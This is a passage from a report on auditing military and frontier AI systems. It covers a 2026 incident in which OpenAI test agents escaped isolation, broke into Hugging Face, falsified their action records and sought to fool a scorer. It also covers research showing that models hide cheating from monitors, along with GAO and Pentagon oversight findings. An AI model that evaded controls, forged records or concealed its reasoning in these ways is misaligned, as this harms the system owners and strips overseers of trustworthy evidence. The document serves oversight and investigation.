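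The two senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably did not settle the captain's decision, given the other signs of danger and the few seconds left. Both had the same recordings, but no recording can show what the captain would have done if he had heard "climbing". Because Fogarty served on Crist's staff, there is reason for caution about Fogarty's opinion that nobody in the US Navy was negligent, though not about the measured altitude.

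### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on its premises and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

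The investigators saw only what OpenAI gave them and had no direct access to its infrastructure. They could ask for more data, and got some. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which set the period to examine (26 June to 13 July) and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. METR states that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

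OpenAI picked the first batch of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so nobody could tell from it how many agents stayed out of the attack. On the investigators' third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had used an improvised message board. METR ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board.

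It used these to count roughly 1,200 agents, which had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. To check for gaps, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so METR estimated when each action happened. It tested its method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact times.

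METR concluded that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's early account, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeats, was that they broke in to steal solutions to the test. Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve in the required way. They had little need to steal answers, because they had worked out how to generate the correct ones within hours of setting up the board, about two days before the main attack. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

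Some evidence was lost before METR began investigating. On 6 July, after agents had caused an outage, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the agents' messaging software, which erased all earlier messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI copied the later messages on 20 July, but by then agents had gained administrator rights over the machines running the software. METR thinks the agents probably didn't alter the messages in any way that mattered, but can't rule it out.

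METR also could not question or rerun the prototype behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. So nobody outside the company could test whether the impossible exercises had caused the cheating by giving the same model only solvable ones. METR did not find out why a large group of agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Its remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

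METR used AI agents to do much of the reading, since many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. These agents were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. The agents reading the transcripts made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR saw no sign that they had lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

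Information about the organisational causes comes mainly from OpenAI. METR had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. OpenAI's technical report covers why the safeguards failed, and the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier.

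A commenter on LessWrong's copy of METR's report blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The complaint is fair, and METR partly concedes it. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that it weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in its judgement calls about drafting and redaction. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to weigh that risk, because it would not need an invitation.

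### What a model's stated reasoning is worth

The reasoning that a language model writes out before it acts may not describe the process that led to the action. A record of the action is better evidence if separate software wrote it, because it shows what the agent did, whatever the agent's reasons were.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings where exploiting a flaw earned rewards. The models learned to exploit the flaw more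 than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

These models are now old, and the rates will differ for others, but an example shows how an investigator could use such rates. Suppose the investigator thinks it equally likely that a planted document did or did not cause an agent's mistake. If the agent would mention the document 25% of the time when it was the cause, and never otherwise, then finding no mention lowers the probability only from 50% to 43% (0.375 ÷ 0.875). On those assumptions, a mention would prove that the document was the cause, so an admission is much stronger evidence than an omission.

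The agents in the Hugging Face case wrote openly about fooling the scorer and falsifying their own records. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified actions, where the record showed one command but the computer had run another. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but a better forgery would have been harder to find. In one case the agent's reasoning confirmed that it had falsified the result, so the reasoning helped to correct the record of actions, which is the stronger kind of evidence. Interpreting the reasoning takes judgement, however. A strict automated search found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50%.

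Agents' written reasoning may not stay this frank. In 2025 OpenAI researchers found that a monitor caught more cheating by reading a model's reasoning than by looking only at its actions. When they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and often went on cheating. OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, and METR suggests this as one possible reason the agents weren't concerned about who might read theirs. Even so, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. Investigators of the next incident may have to rely more on agents' actions, and will need records of those actions that the agents can't access.

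### What each kind of record settled

| Record | *Vincennes*, 1988 | OpenAI's agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements and messages | The airliner was climbing and sending a civilian code | How the agents divided up the work, and when they turned to Hugging Face |
| Recorded actions | Which aircraft the operator had selected, and for how long | That about 700 agents took part; some individual commands remain doubtful |
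| People's testimony or models' reasoning | What the crew believed, but not why | What the agents said they wanted, which fits what they did |
| Missing records | What the captain had on screen | Messages from before 6 July, and reruns of the main model |

In both cases the investigators learned most by comparing records that could not all fail in the same way. The petty officer's memory and the radar tapes had different weaknesses, so when they disagreed, Fogarty knew where to look. An agent's actions and reasoning are usually in the same transcript, and in July a restart of an agent's workspace could wipe the latest part of both, but messages the agent had already posted survived on the board. For the vehicle tool, the intelligence desk's log is a useful separate record, even though its clock is 90 seconds slow.

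## Acting on findings, and what oversight of US military AI has found

An auditor who finds ten wrong flags among 82 can report them but usually can't order anyone to act on them. The ministry can limit where units use the vehicle tool, retrain the analysts, roll the software back to an earlier version, suspend the tool, review its approval again, or retire it.

### Choosing a response and seeing it through

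The owners and times in this table are suggestions for the invented ministry.

| Response | When it fits | Who orders it | Takes effect in | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit use | The errors come from one kind of place or task | Unit commander | Hours | Locations of new flags in the log |
| Retrain users | The tool meets its limit, but analysts miss its errors | Head of training | Weeks | Planted errors, before and after the course |
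| Roll back | An update caused the errors | Office that controls software versions | A day or two | Fingerprints, then a new sample |
| Suspend | Serious harm may come before anyone knows the cause | Shift supervisor | Minutes | No new flags on any workstation |
| Review again | The approval no longer fits the tool or its use | Approving official, with lawyers | Weeks | Whether units keep to the new conditions |
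| Retire | No affordable repair would make the tool worth keeping | Ministry | Months | No copies in use, records preserved |

Each finding needs one named owner. A committee is a poor owner because each member can assume that someone else is dealing with the orchards. The owner needs a deadline, and the ministry should settle beforehand what happens if it passes without a decision. A sensible default is that the tool stops showing flags from the disputed ground after seven days. At 14 extra errors a day, this would limit the total to 98, compared with 294 after three weeks of waiting.

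More people should have the authority to stop the tool than to restart it. A shift supervisor should be able to suspend it on suspicion, but after a serious finding only the approving official should be able to restart it. Some suspensions may be unnecessary, because the weekly check of 82 flags raises two or three false alarms a year even when the tool works as approved. If each false alarm led to a three-day suspension, the unit would lose between 1,140 and 1,710 correct flags a year.

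Finally, someone has to check later that the response worked. In its November 2024 *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s ...*, the US Defense Department's inspector general counts a recommendation as "resolved" once managers have agreed to it or proposed a remedy, and as "closed" only after the inspector general has verified the remedy. One of the evaluation's two recommendations was closed, and the other was only resolved.

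The check can mislead if the first sample was unlucky. Suppose the tool's true error rate was 8% all along and the first 82 flags happened to include ten wrong ones. A second sample of the same size would contain six or seven wrong flags on average, and the ministry would credit its remedy with an improvement that came from chance. If the remedy is a new version of the tool, the auditor can avoid this by running the old and new versions on the same pictures. For other remedies, the auditor needs a larger sample.

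### What to do at 12%

Suppose the tool's 200 daily flags in the valley come half from open ground, where 5% are wrong, and half from among trees, where 19% are. Suppose also that analysts catch 70% of the wrong flags. The main options then compare as follows, per day:

| Response | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Wrong flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 176 | 24 | About 7 |
| Retrain analysts until they catch 90% | 176 | 24 | About 2 |
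| Limit the tool to open ground | 95 | 5 | 1 or 2 |
| Suspend the tool | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Limiting the tool to open ground is the best option. It prevents about four-fifths of the wrong acceptances and keeps more than half of the correct warnings. The commander can do it today without new approval, because nobody ever approved the tool for ground with more than 10% tree cover. A sample of 82 is too small to prove that the tool performs worse among trees, but the case for the limit doesn't depend on that.

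The commander may object that the unit loses 81 correct warnings a day from the orchards. That is a serious loss. As a compromise, the tool could show those flags, but none would be passed on until a drone had taken another picture from a different angle. A second analyst would help less, because a picture that fools one analyst is likely to fool another. The compromise would still take the tool outside its approval, so the approving official would have to agree to it first.

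In the following week, the auditor should draw a larger sample from the open ground. If the error rate there is also 12%, the restriction has solved only part of the problem, and the ministry should suspend the tool or add a second check everywhere. Meanwhile, engineers can run the previous version on the same pictures and roll back the update if it caused the errors. Retraining the analysts is also worthwhile, but it takes weeks and doesn't stop the tool from being used in woodland. Retiring the tool because of errors in one valley would be premature.

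If accepted flags instead go straight to the artillery, seven wrong flags a day could mean seven fire missions against farms, so the supervisor should suspend the tool before anyone looks for the cause.

### Reviewing the approval during use

An approval rests on technical and legal judgements, and both can go out of date. HS Today's *'Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions' Needed for DoD Acquisitions* quotes GAO, the audit office of Congress, as saying that a fielded AI system needs continuous monitoring in case new data make it worse. The legal judgement can go out of date even if the software stays the same. If the lawyers assumed that analysts would check carefully, a test in which analysts miss three in ten planted errors is a reason to ask the lawyers to reconsider. Kwik's proposal to treat every approval as provisional would make such reviews routine.

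The main objection is that full reviews slow down updates. Suppose the contractor sends an update every two weeks, and a full review takes five days of testing and ten days of legal work. The 26 updates would need 390 days of review a year, so the reviewers would fall further behind with each one. Delay can also do harm. If an update would prevent 14 errors a day, a 15-day review would allow 210 errors.

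A ministry can recover most of that time by scaling each review to the size of the change. It could run every update through a one-day automatic test and keep the full review for updates that alter the targets or terrain, or that worsen the results in any approved condition. If three updates a year need the full review, the total falls to 71 days. The one-day test can miss problems in conditions it doesn't cover, so an update that does worse only in fog will pass if the test doesn't include fog. The ministry can also keep the tool out of the orchards until a review ends, accepting that it will miss some warnings there in order to avoid wrong flags.

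Urgent military need may justify fielding an update before its full review. The ministry should then set an end date for the exception, or the temporary version may still be running two years later.

### GAO's ten cases

American oversight bodies have focused more on the people and procedures that would have to respond to AI errors than on the errors of particular tools. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Defense Department carries out its policy of "responsible AI", which is meant to make its systems safe and trustworthy. A Senate report on the defence bill for fiscal 2025 had called for the review.

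GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project, or "use case", each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post, lists them as the five armed services, the Special Operations and Cyber Commands, and three agencies that handle military intelligence, mapping and imagery, and threat reduction. The projects included AI agents and automatic target recognition, which the vehicle tool performs. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, and GAO's case summaries reflect information up to March 2026.

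Six of the ten respondents said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said they had not. An office that has looked for risks and found some is in a better position than one that never looked, and the survey answers alone don't show which of the other four had looked.

Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. KJZZ reports that some of the projects were still at an early stage, so the three "don't know" answers are less alarming than they would be for tools already in combat. But engineers decide early on what a system records, and monitoring is harder to add later.

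Press accounts differ on what four respondents said about their projects' requirements. According to KJZZ, they said the requirements weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", six broad aims that the department adopted in 2021. According to EconoTimes, they said no requirement matched the tenets. If EconoTimes is right, the projects might still meet the tenets in practice, but an auditor would have no requirement to check them against. KJZZ's wording could mean the same thing, or it could mean that some requirements conflict with the tenets.

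Other answers were more favourable. All ten components had taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities, so some components seem to have had a body before they had settled what it would do.

Bot Mutiny also reports that the Marine Corps complained of having no responsible-AI tools it could use for classified work, and that the Air Force complained that suppliers disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of their proprietary models. A contract with audit rights could have prevented the Air Force's problem.

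### Why three in ten is not 30%

The department had reported 378 use cases by February 2026, and officials told GAO that the true total was probably higher. GAO warns, with good reason, against generalising its findings to all use cases, so it does not follow that about 113 of the 378 have uncertain monitoring.

The ten cases were not a random sample. The share of projects with uncertain monitoring would be higher across the department than in the survey if the components tended to offer their best-documented projects, and lower if GAO sought out difficult cases. Taking one case from each component also gives an agency with three projects the same weight as a service with a hundred.

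Even if the ten projects had been a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%, or between 25 and 247 of the 378 projects. The survey does show that the problem exists, because officials on three military AI projects could not say whether anyone would monitor them. That may be enough reason for Congress to ask about the rest.

### The office behind the policy

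By April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 efforts in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. A training course and a monitoring system each count as one effort, so the number of unfinished efforts doesn't measure how much risk remains.

The Responsible AI Division, which coordinates this work, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while their office was reorganising. That left three people for 378 projects, although the department leaves most of the implementation to the services and agencies. These still need someone to consult, and Military Times reports that six of the ten services and agencies said that sharing resources and practices would help them apply the tenets.

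The forum for such sharing, the Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four components told GAO that collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. According to Bot Mutiny, the Air Force had trouble getting other components' practices while it built its own oversight structure. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, so GAO thinks it could lapse again.

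GAO recommended that the department write the charter and deal with the division's staffing. The department agreed to both by email. KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October, which is unsurprising after eight days. The lack of a completion date is more worrying. The recommendations do have an owner, and GAO will confirm any action before it closes them, but it can't order the department to act.

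The department has been slow to act on earlier recommendations, even where it at least partly agreed with them. According to ExecutiveGov, GAO now wants Congress to press two of them. Under the first, the department would spell out which organisations handle which parts of AI collaboration. Under the second, it would assign someone to identify its AI workforce, with a timeline. GAO records that the department partly agreed to the workforce timeline, planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money, but had sent GAO nothing further by September 2025.

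### The inspector general on civilian harm and on Maven

If the vehicle tool contributed to a farmer's death, somebody would have to receive the family's report, investigate it and trace the strike back to the tool's flag. A programme that the department launched in 2022 to reduce civilian harm is responsible for part of that work. It could supply some of the outcome records that an audit of a targeting tool needs, although it is not specifically about AI.

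The department's inspector general reviewed the programme in May 2026. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that officials had proposed eliminating or shrinking major parts of it. Meetings had stopped, staff had left or moved, and some funding had ended, although nobody had formally decided the programme's future. The inspector general warned that the department "may not comply" with its civilian harm policy, which federal law requires. Al Jazeera's *تقرير داخلي للبنتاغون*, relaying The Intercept, adds that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 main objectives by the end of 2025.

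Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army Secretary, Dan Driscoll, that the department was breaking the law. Driscoll replied that the department remained committed to reducing civilian harm and that some of the disruption came from reorganisation. Al Jazeera quotes Wes Bryant, who used to lead harm assessments at the programme's main centre, as calling the inspector general's review a whitewash that ignored a deliberate attempt to close the programme immediately.

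The staffing figures support the critics on the size of the cuts, but they don't establish the intention behind them. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, a Truthout article that also relays reporting from The Intercept, puts the centre's staff at 40 in January 2025 and nine by the end of that year. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, went from ten civilian harm reduction staff to one. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The assistant may well help the remaining staff read more reports, but it can't make site visits.

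The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed by US operations in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The count excludes deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. A lower figure next year could mean that fewer civilians died or that fewer people were there to record the deaths. Truthout reports that when the monitoring group Airwars tried to send evidence of casualties to Southern Command, the command said it had no infrastructure for handling such reports. An auditor who relied on that command's records could clear a targeting tool only because complaints about it were never recorded.

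In *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, Rose and Allam (2026) describe a backlash that could lead to a partial restoration of the programme.

Project Maven, which detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, is the closest American counterpart to the vehicle tool. The inspector general's January 2022 evaluation of Maven covered how officials monitored and managed its contracts. The November 2024 evaluation covered how the department's AI office governs and buys AI. Neither was designed to measure how often Maven is wrong or how often analysts catch its mistakes.

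### The argument over speed

The department's leaders think slowness is the greater danger. In his January 2026 strategy, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth put AI development on a "wartime footing", set new timelines and told the department to measure new AI by its effect on missions. In a speech at SpaceX that month, he said that military AI was a race and that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the effects of "imperfect alignment". He called staffing and committee cycles of months and years unacceptable.

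This is a serious argument. Without the vehicle tool, a unit on the plain loses 190 correct warnings a day, and soldiers may die while a committee waits to meet. Reviewers rarely get the blame for those deaths, so they may give too little weight to the harm from delay.

The usual reply is that commanders adopt a system faster when they have reason to trust it. DoD's 2022 *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* made this argument, promising that the approach would reduce hesitancy and saying that it "enables us to move faster". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. GAO has made a similar case about weapons in general. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, GAO compared the department with companies that bring complex products to market quickly by involving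 testers early and testing repeatedly during development. GAO concluded that copying them could speed up acquisition. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

The reply is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The department's promise was a prediction, and what works for commercial products may not work for weapons. A stronger test would compare similar military tools that received different amounts of testing and measure how long it took before units were using them properly, including any time lost when a tool was withdrawn.

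Hegseth's argument is stronger against slow committees than against oversight in general. Leaving seven posts empty doesn't speed up any approvals. When the council stopped meeting, the components had to work alone on problems that others might already have solved, which probably slowed them down.

### A new name, and what Congress has done

On 13 November 2026 the department renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office contains the Responsible AI Division. President Trump had ordered agencies in September to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that existing programmes continue unchanged. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) cites Marine Corps guidance from October that rules on responsible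 use don't change with the name. The department announced a logo and a website, but did not announce a charter for the council or new staff for the division.

An earlier change in the office's reporting line may matter more. Until August 2025 the office reported directly to the deputy defence secretary, and it now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. A defence official promised at the time, in MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*, that the move would add no "additional review layers". The office has primary responsibility for spreading AI through the department and for overseeing its responsible use. If its own tool showed a 12% error rate, the staff who had to recommend a suspension would work for people with a deadline to field the tool.

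Unlike GAO, Congress can impose deadlines. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the department to set up a team to assess and oversee its AI models, and to notify Congress when it waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon. Under both provisions, the department still examines its own systems. In a letter of 21 September 2026, the Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons complained that agencies were putting the adoption of AI ahead of effective governance. A Senate panel has approved further rules on military AI and autonomous weapons, but they are not yet law.

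## What secrecy and combat take away from an audit

Even a well-staffed oversight office with firm deadlines would have trouble auditing the vehicle tool in a war. Patrols can't reach most of the places the tool flags, drones crash with their recordings on board, and the enemy changes its tactics. Many of the people with the strongest interest in the audit's results may not see them.

### Flags that nobody can check

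Suppose the tool has raised 1,000 flags, and patrols and later imagery can confirm or refute only 400 of them. Forty of those prove wrong, an error rate of 10% among the checked flags. The error rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 4% (40 errors), if the other 600 were all right, to 64% (640 errors), if they were all wrong. Statisticians call these limits worst-case bounds because they assume nothing about the unchecked flags.

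The range is so wide that the auditor can't conclude that the tool exceeds its approved limit of 5%. If only 10 of the 600 unchecked flags are wrong, the total is 50 in 1,000, which is exactly the limit. More data of the same kind would not narrow the range. If patrols checked 4,000 of 10,000 flags and found 400 wrong, the range would still be 4% to 64%, because its width equals the share of flags that nobody checked.

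Strikes give auditors good reason to doubt that the unchecked flags resemble the checked ones. When artillery hits a target, a drone usually films the impact and an officer assesses the damage, but when a flag leads to no strike, the vehicle drives away and nobody goes back to look. The struck targets have also passed further checks by the analyst, the intelligence desk and the commander, so they should include fewer mistakes. Suppose 300 of the 400 checked flags led to strikes and 18 of those were wrong (6%), while 22 of the other 100 were wrong (22%). If the 600 unchecked flags led to no strikes and 22% of them are wrong too, the tool made 172 errors in 1,000 flags, or about 17%, while an auditor who examined only strikes would have reported 6%.

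Strikes leave more evidence than cases where nobody fired, but it is often worse. From the air, a farmer's burnt tractor can look much like a burnt army truck, and the farmer may be dead. If nobody fired on him, a patrol can ask him what he was driving. The officer who assesses the damage may also belong to the unit that ordered the strike and prefer to find that the target was military. The most harmful errors are therefore among the easiest to misclassify. A defence ministry can reduce this bias by keeping the pictures from before the impact and showing them to assessors who don't know whether a strike followed.

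The best remedy for missing outcomes is to pick a small random sample of the unchecked flags and do whatever it takes to find out whether each was right, for instance by sending a second drone or interviewing residents once the front has moved. Suppose the auditor picks 60 of the 600 and finds 12 wrong. The estimate for all 1,000 flags is then 160 errors, or 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 23%. The auditor can now establish that the tool exceeds its limit, which was not possible with the 400 convenient checks alone. If patrols can't reach 15 of the 60, some of the uncertainty returns. With nine wrong among the 45 they did reach, the overall rate could be anywhere from 13% to 28%, even before accounting for sampling error.

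If even that is too dangerous, the auditor can state an assumption about the unchecked flags and calculate from it. If they are between half and three times as likely to be wrong as the checked ones, between 7% and 22% of all flags are wrong. Readers who doubt the assumption can redo the calculation with their own.

### Records that combat destroys

The unchecked flags at least appear in a log, but combat also destroys logs. In 2023 researchers at RUSI, a defence think tank in London, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and any data a drone has not yet sent is lost with it. A one-way attack drone destroys its own recorder even when it works as intended, and no army will fit a crash-proof recorder to an aircraft that costs a few hundred dollars. Jamming stops drones from sending records when they matter most, because the Ukrainian modules that guide a drone after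 it loses its link are then acting without supervision.

These losses bias the audit because they are heaviest near the fighting. Suppose the tool raises 500 flags in quiet areas, where 4% are wrong and 95% of the records survive. It raises another 500 near the front, where 16% are wrong and 40% of the records survive. The auditor receives 675 records with 51 errors and calculates an error rate of 7.6%, but the true rate is 10%. If the auditor knows that half the flags came from the front, they can recover the 10% figure by weighting the two areas equally, provided the surviving records from the front resemble the lost ones.

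The ministry therefore has to know how many records it has lost, even if it can't recover them. Each drone can number its flags and send the latest number whenever the link allows. If the ground station receives flag 412 and then, after an hour of jamming, flag 431, the ministry knows that 18 are missing. Drones should send small records first, because over a badly jammed link that carries 2 kilobits a second, a 2 KB log entry takes eight seconds and a 25 MB video clip takes 28 hours.

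Storage on the drone runs out too. A 64 GB card holds about 28 hours of video at 5 megabits a second, so a drone that flies ten hours a day and can't upload will start to overwrite its first day's video on the third day. Saving only the clips around each vehicle the drone flags makes the card last nearly two weeks, but loses the footage that would show the vehicles it missed. For one-way drones, the best available record is the video that reaches the operator before impact and footage from a second drone filming the strike.

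### Enemies and software that change within days

Even complete records can go out of date before anyone analyses them. In 2024, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, gave Congress an example from Ukraine. He wrote that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, was about 70% effective at hitting its targets when Ukraine first used it, but 6% effective six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. The shell is not an AI system, and the figures come from a single witness. But the average time between a fault appearing and the next quarterly audit is also about six weeks, so the shell would have been nearly useless by the time auditors examined it.

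Armies respond by changing their own equipment. Ukrainian drone makers work closely with front-line units and can alter software within days or weeks, which leaves auditors too little time to vouch for any one version. To show that the vehicle tool's error rate is below 8%, an auditor needs about 440 checked flags. At 200 flags a day, of which patrols can check 40%, that takes five and a half days, even if the checkable flags are representative. If the contractor replaces the software every three days, each version produces only 240 checkable flags. An auditor needs only 82 checked flags, about a day's worth, to detect a jump to 12%, but if the patrol reports arrive nine days later, the unit will be three versions further on.

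The quick automatic test of every update is part of the remedy, provided the ministry keeps adding recent pictures, especially of decoys that fooled the tool. The auditor can combine field results from versions that perform alike on those pictures. The auditor should also state the limits of each conclusion, such as "version 2.3, against the decoys known on 12 May". The test can include only tricks the enemy has already used, so supervisors still need their power to suspend the tool on suspicion.

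### Who may see the records

Secrecy barely limits what a fully cleared auditor can find out, but it limits who can rely on the findings or challenge them. A ministry has good reasons for some secrecy. If it published a report that the tool performs badly among trees, the enemy would know to park vehicles there.

In most countries, people must have both a clearance and a recognised need to know before they can read secret records. Legislators may get a briefing without the records, or read the records without help from technical staff, and either way they can't tell voters what they learned. The family of the farmer who died can't ask a court for log entry 48,213 if they don't know that software flagged his tractor.

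Even if victims know about an audit record, the court may not get it. American courts let the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security, a rule the Supreme Court laid down in 1953 in United States v. Reynolds. An Air Force bomber had crashed in 1948 while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. About half a century later, the daughter of one of the dead men obtained it. It described mechanical failures and missed maintenance, and contained little or nothing about the secret equipment. Judges still declined to reopen the case in 2005, because details of the bomber might have been sensitive in 1953. An audit record that victims need can stay out of reach for decades in the same way.

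Closed hearings help in part. In Britain, a civil court can hear secret evidence in private. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the side that has to leave the room, but after seeing the evidence generally may not discuss the case with that side. The family's advocate could read that A-17 accepted the flag in 4.4 seconds, but could not ask the family whether the farmer crossed that field every morning, a habit the unit might have known about.

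An inspector with security clearance can examine more than a court usually would, but the public then has to trust the inspector. The ministry can help the inspector earn that trust by publishing figures that don't help the enemy, such as how many flags the inspector checked and whether the tool stayed within its limits. It can also publish a hash of its logs every day and set a date for releasing the logs themselves. Historians and others could then confirm that nobody had altered the logs after the hashes were published.

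### What a supplier can see inside a classified network

Secrecy also keeps records from the companies that supply the software. In 2026 this became part of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no way to verify that the military complied.

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Anthropic could not see the prompts military users typed after it handed over the model. The government version, Claude Gov, recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitoring could not block anything. The company also could not alter a deployed model or shut it down. Lin called the terms "a purely contractual limit".

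A supplier in this position finds out about a breach only if somebody mentions it. An unnamed senior official claimed in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, the software company through which the military used Claude, whether the model had been used in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The official took the question as a sign of disapproval. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a similar account from unnamed sources. Anthropic denied having discussed specific operations with the department, or with partners beyond routine technical matters. In court, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, cited a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, apparently the same episode.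 Nobody in court disputed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the department he had no objection to that use. If the officials' account is right, the Pentagon treated asking a question, the only check open to the supplier, as a hostile act.

### What the two sides wanted

Amodei told the department that Anthropic based its limits on "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and was not second-guessing how the department conducts operations. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

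Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. An unnamed Pentagon official objected, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its terms. According to Albergotti's unnamed sources, the exchange concerned a hypothetical missile attack on the United States. Anthropic called the accusation "patently false" and said that every draft of its terms had allowed missile defence.

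The risk of delaying a strike is a good argument against giving a supplier a veto during combat, but a much weaker one against an audit, because the inspection could take place a month later.

The department also worried about what it could verify. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that it would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", with possible hidden biases or backdoors. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that in July government lawyers described AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque". The worry is reasonable, because no test can prove that a model has no hidden fault. But it applies to every supplier, and Lin recorded the government's concession that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

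### OpenAI's answer

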